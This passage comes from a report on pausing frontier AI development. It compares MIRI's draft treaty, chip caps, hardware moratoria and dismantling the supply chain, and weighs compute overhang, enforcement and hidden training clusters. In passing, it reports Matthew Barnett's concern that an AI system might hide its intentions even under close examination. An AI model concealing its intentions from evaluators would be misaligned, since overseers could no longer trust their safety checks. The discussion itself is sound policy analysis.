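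This makes a slowdown safer for the United States but its end more dangerous for everyone. The chips that would let American companies recover their lead also form the overhang, and the government would release them in the middle of a race. As with the Soviet tests of 1961, the restart would be fast because the means were already in place, and competition with a rival would make it hurried. Parrack also considers how the advantage could disappear, for example if export controls failed or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

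An agreement with China would remove some of this pressure and could last for years or decades. But, like Plan A, it would leave more unused compute the longer it lasted.

Companies acting alone are least able to maintain a limit. They can break a voluntary promise whenever a competitor does, and Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between companies would raise legal problems unless the government supported them. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa puts the chance of a slowdown at zero, arguing that Elon Musk would never take part. This is a fair objection to a purely voluntary limit, but the estimate is too confident because a law would not need Musk's consent.

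A regulator who doubts that a limit will last should therefore prefer one that creates little overhang. Anthropic's 14-day wait could end tomorrow without a noticeable jump, and ending a 15 percent cap would release about the same multiple of compute after five years as after one. But these rules also gain the least time, from a few weeks to about a year. A limit that holds AI at one level for many years could gain much more, but only under an authority that can outlast several governments and then lift the limit slowly.

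## Pauses that also cap hardware and have no end date

A pause that also limits chip production lets less compute accumulate, and a pause with no end date gives developers no scheduled restart to prepare for. Some campaigners for a pause want both. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes a pause of indeterminate length that also covers hardware improvements, and acknowledges that leaving them out could create a serious overhang. In principle, these changes remove the first and third premises of the overhang argument. Whether they would in practice depends largely on what happens to existing chips and factories, and on how anyone would decide to lift the pause.

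### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press all other countries to join. The treaty would limit training as follows:

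| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not legally repeat the training runs that produced the best of them. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce dangerous AI, and because better algorithms keep making models of the same size more capable.

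The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many small sites, more efficient chip designs and advances in chip manufacturing. Work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the cluster of chips that inspectors had to find would shrink by a factor of three each year, until ordinary consumer computers were enough for the same training. Over ten years, algorithms would become about 59,000 times more efficient, or only three times if the restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of that rate.

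The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues would keep it until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they took on, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the AI.

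### Existing chips stay, and factories keep running

The treaty would destroy almost no hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. The owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the operators would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a model does.

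Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the same efficiency, a data center with 100,000 of them would reach it in less than three hours and could finish a run 1,000 times larger in about four months. A government that expelled the inspectors could start training almost at once. It might have more compute for a single project than any company had before the pause, since it could combine chips that competing companies had used for different purposes.

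New production could continue too, as long as inspectors tracked each chip from the factory to a declared data center. The draft lets the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year so that no country builds up the capacity for a rapid breakout. But the council acts only by consensus, so either country could block the cap. Without a cap, the stock of chips could keep growing, even if each new chip were no better than the last.

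The cap is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and modestly expanding the stock, but it would still require deep cuts in production. If the stock has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates, that year's chips make up about 62 percent of it. If chips last four years, keeping the stock constant means replacing a quarter of it each year, so factories would eventually have to cut production by about 59 percent. If chips last six years, the cut would be about 73 percent. Freezing production at its current level would instead let the stock grow to about 2.5 times its current size if chips last four years, or 3.7 times if they last six.

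Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips would let a country break out sooner. If governments decommissioned the chips along with the supply chain, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips because they think inspectors can track them and check their use well enough, and because people get a lot of value from existing AI.

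### From locked chips to dismantled factories

Other proposals differ mainly in how much they would leave in place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a Compute Pause Button that would build part of the limit into the hardware. Chips might block training beyond a set number of operations or need a license to run. Quotas would limit production, and regulators would adjust the training threshold when new models matched older ones with less compute. The paper describes the halt as temporary, and the chips, factories and design teams would all remain. Whoever controlled the licenses could restart development very quickly or raise the limits in steps.

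Locks of this kind are not ready, however. Scher and colleagues think secure versions would take two to five years to develop and perhaps another one or two to fit to existing chips. Until then, a pause would depend on inspectors inside the data centers.

A 2026 proposal for a hardware moratorium would stop the production and sale of new AI chips for training data centers. Governments would enforce it through export controls on the machines that print advanced chips and through agreements with the factories. Supporters argue that a factory costing more than $20 billion is hard to hide, while data centers are easy to hide and ideas and code spread freely. Companies could keep using existing chips to serve customers for as long as the chips lasted. Like the software-first slowdown that Forethought leans toward, the moratorium would let algorithms keep improving. Its supporters answer the overhang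 objection by saying that governments can let production resume in small steps.

Governments could lift a moratorium on AI chips all at once. Some of the processes that make AI chips also make phone chips, so many factories would have kept their machines running and their engineers employed during the moratorium. Those factories could probably return to making AI chips within months, and labs would have years of better algorithms to run on the new chips.

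Plan S, one of AI Futures Project's four alternatives to Plan A, would stop new training and algorithmic research worldwide by 2030. Existing data centers would keep running existing models under inspection. Progress would slow at least tenfold, but the deal could plausibly collapse within a decade, and development might then restart with a compute overhang.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, makes the more drastic proposal of getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people who handed in chips that officials had missed. According to the essay, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best chips, has resisted Chinese industrial espionage because the knowledge of how to make them is held by teams rather than by any single employee. Governments might have to watch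 former staff in case they restarted production in secret. Another supporter of this approach would disperse the teams so that their knowledge was lost.

| Proposal | Chips left | Factories and knowledge left | Likely speed of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Nearly all, under inspection | Factories running, perhaps under a cap; little new research | Training within days |
| Compute Pause Button | Nearly all, with limits built in | Factories under quotas; design teams | Training as soon as regulators unlock the chips |
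| Hardware moratorium | Existing stock, aging | Factories making other chips; algorithms still improving | Training at once; new chips within months |
| Plan S | Existing stock, under inspection | Little new research on algorithms | Training within days |
| Dismantling | Only those that officials miss | Written records, scattered staff, published algorithms | A decade or more |

Only dismantling removes most of the physical overhang. The other designs can keep it from growing, but the existing chips would remain, and inspectors would have to keep stopping people from training on them year after year. Even dismantling needs some lasting enforcement, because governments would have to watch for attempts to rebuild, but they would have much longer to notice one.

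### Why an open-ended pause might never end

In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. Governments might impose such a pause openly, or regulate so strictly that the effect is the same, as he thinks happened to American nuclear power. They might also keep extending a short pause. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out.

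Barnett expected a pause on AI to keep getting extended, for two reasons. If regulators demanded proof that a new system was safe, he doubted that developers could supply it within decades, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He also thought the overhang would grow during the pause, making people more afraid to end it.

The history he cites is less one-sided than he suggests. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing among the bans that governments later made permanent, since a 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere. But the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium in 1961 with what was then its largest series of tests, so a pause can end in a rush of testing even when a permanent ban follows.

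A limit on chips weakens his second reason. If the stock of chips stays constant and research on algorithms slows to almost nothing, the expected jump hardly grows, and a government has about as much to fear from lifting the pause in its tenth year as in its second. Under an open-ended ban on training alone, Barnett's concern would become more serious every year. The two replies to the overhang argument therefore work better together.

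His first reason depends on what evidence people would accept. PauseAI wants development to resume when developers can build provably safe AI, which is close to the standard Barnett considers unreachable. Scher and colleagues ask for a track record and expert agreement, which researchers could achieve. But most of that record would come from models that existed before the pause or stayed below its limits, and anyone who wanted to keep the pause could say that such results prove little about superintelligence. The United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits, so either government could prolong the pause if it remained skeptical.

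Barnett objects to such a pause partly because he expects AI to make people far richer and to speed up cures for disease and aging, so people alive today would lose a great deal from a long delay. PauseAI acknowledges a related danger, which it credits to Bostrom, that AI development could become taboo and humanity would then face other existential risks without AI's help. To avoid this, it proposes stating in advance the conditions for resuming development and banning only the largest general models. The MIRI agreement would preserve current AI services, but not the larger benefits that Barnett expects from future ones.

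### The power needed to enforce it

Barnett thought perhaps the most salient objection to an indefinite pause was that it would probably require a world government. He thought a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, because any country that left might become enormously rich. He compared the problem to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate although the rewards are much smaller. Enforcement would also get harder as computing became cheaper, and police would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. If an international ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, and its price then halved every two to three years as it has in the past, hardware would return to its original price in seven to ten years.

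That calculation assumes chips keep improving. Under the MIRI draft, research into better chips would stop, and a cap could keep new ones scarce, so the price would be much less likely to fall. Enforcement could then focus on a small industry. Astral Codex Ten notes that the companies able to design or make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules for chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database, yet a month's supply costs only $14.

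The comparison works well for chips but badly for research. Under the MIRI draft, officials would interview AI researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could plausibly track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. How intrusive the pause becomes depends on how many of these people could make a dangerous discovery.

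Barnett thought small groups produced much of the algorithmic progress, and later evidence gives him some support. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations covered in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* with only eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring.

Barnett also thought that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The MIRI ban begins at the same number of operations. If he is right, a run just under the limit could become dangerous, and the coalition would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan might fail if someone discovered a very different way to build AI, which is why they want to restrict research too. Capping chips therefore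 wouldn't inevitably lead to a police state, but a pause that lasted decades could drift toward one if its limits on research failed.

### A short pause that also stops chips

Barnett thought an indefinite pause was much worse than a brief one. A brief pause avoids most of his objections, but if chips and algorithms keep improving, developers soon make up the lost time. If the pause also stopped that progress, even a short delay would be permanent. The figures below apply the report's round numbers to a one-year pause, with chips doubling and algorithms tripling each year unless the pause stops them.

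| What stops for a year | Jump at the end | Time recovered | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 6-fold | 12 months | None |
| Large runs and chip production | 3-fold | About 7 months | About 5 months |
| Large runs and research on algorithms | 2-fold | About 5 months | About 7 months |
| All three | None | None | 12 months |

In the last row, AI progress follows its original curve but stays a year behind it. Everyone gains a year, and no future government has to keep a growing stock of chips from being used.

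A one-year halt would probably gain less than a year of delay, because manufacturers could expand their factories during the halt and then produce chips faster than before. Companies also own millions of chips they have not installed, so a halt in production would have to cover installation too. Governments would need much of the same inspection system as for a long pause, though they could take it down sooner. A year may also be too short to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough, in which case a short pause would only postpone the danger.

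### Secret projects when compute is scarce

A hidden stock of compute becomes more valuable as the compute available to everyone else shrinks. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could require their owners to declare. The other 1 percent would be about 200,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A secret project that obtained half of that 1 percent would have 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If governments then destroyed the large data centers, the project's share would rise to half.

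A member of the AI Futures Project raised this problem when a reader asked why Plan A didn't dismantle the supply chain. He thought dismantling it might be as good as Plan A or better. But he imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips still working in 2040, while talks about a safe restart dragged on. Its algorithms might have improved 10- to 100-fold by then. With a 100-fold improvement, a little over three years of computing on those chips could match Zach Stein-Perlman's hypothetical 10³⁰-operation run for powerful AI.

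A project that large would be hard to hide in one place. The next table extends Scher and colleagues' arithmetic to larger clusters and gives their view of how hard each would be to find.

| H100s in one cluster | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ |
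| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 3 × 10²⁷ |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which inspectors might miss, could complete a training run as large as GPT-4's in about eight months. That run alone would not be a threat, since much stronger models already exist, but hidden chips become dangerous when combined with new algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, the same cluster could do the work of about 240,000 chips using the old methods. If efficiency improved at a tenth of that rate, it could do the work of fewer than 2,000.

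The draft treaty requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on both countries' intelligence agencies and on protected whistleblowers to cover this gap.

Keeping the chips does have one advantage over dismantling them. If inspectors discovered a secret project, governments with working data centers could respond with far more compute than the cheater had. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the country that complied finished takeoff first for this reason. If governments had dismantled their chips, they would have to find the project and shut it down, because they could not expect to overtake it.

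But with the same reserve, suspicion of a secret project could start a race. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, an open-ended pause would end as suddenly as one with a fixed date, and with less warning. Under the MIRI agreement, leaders could start training within days.
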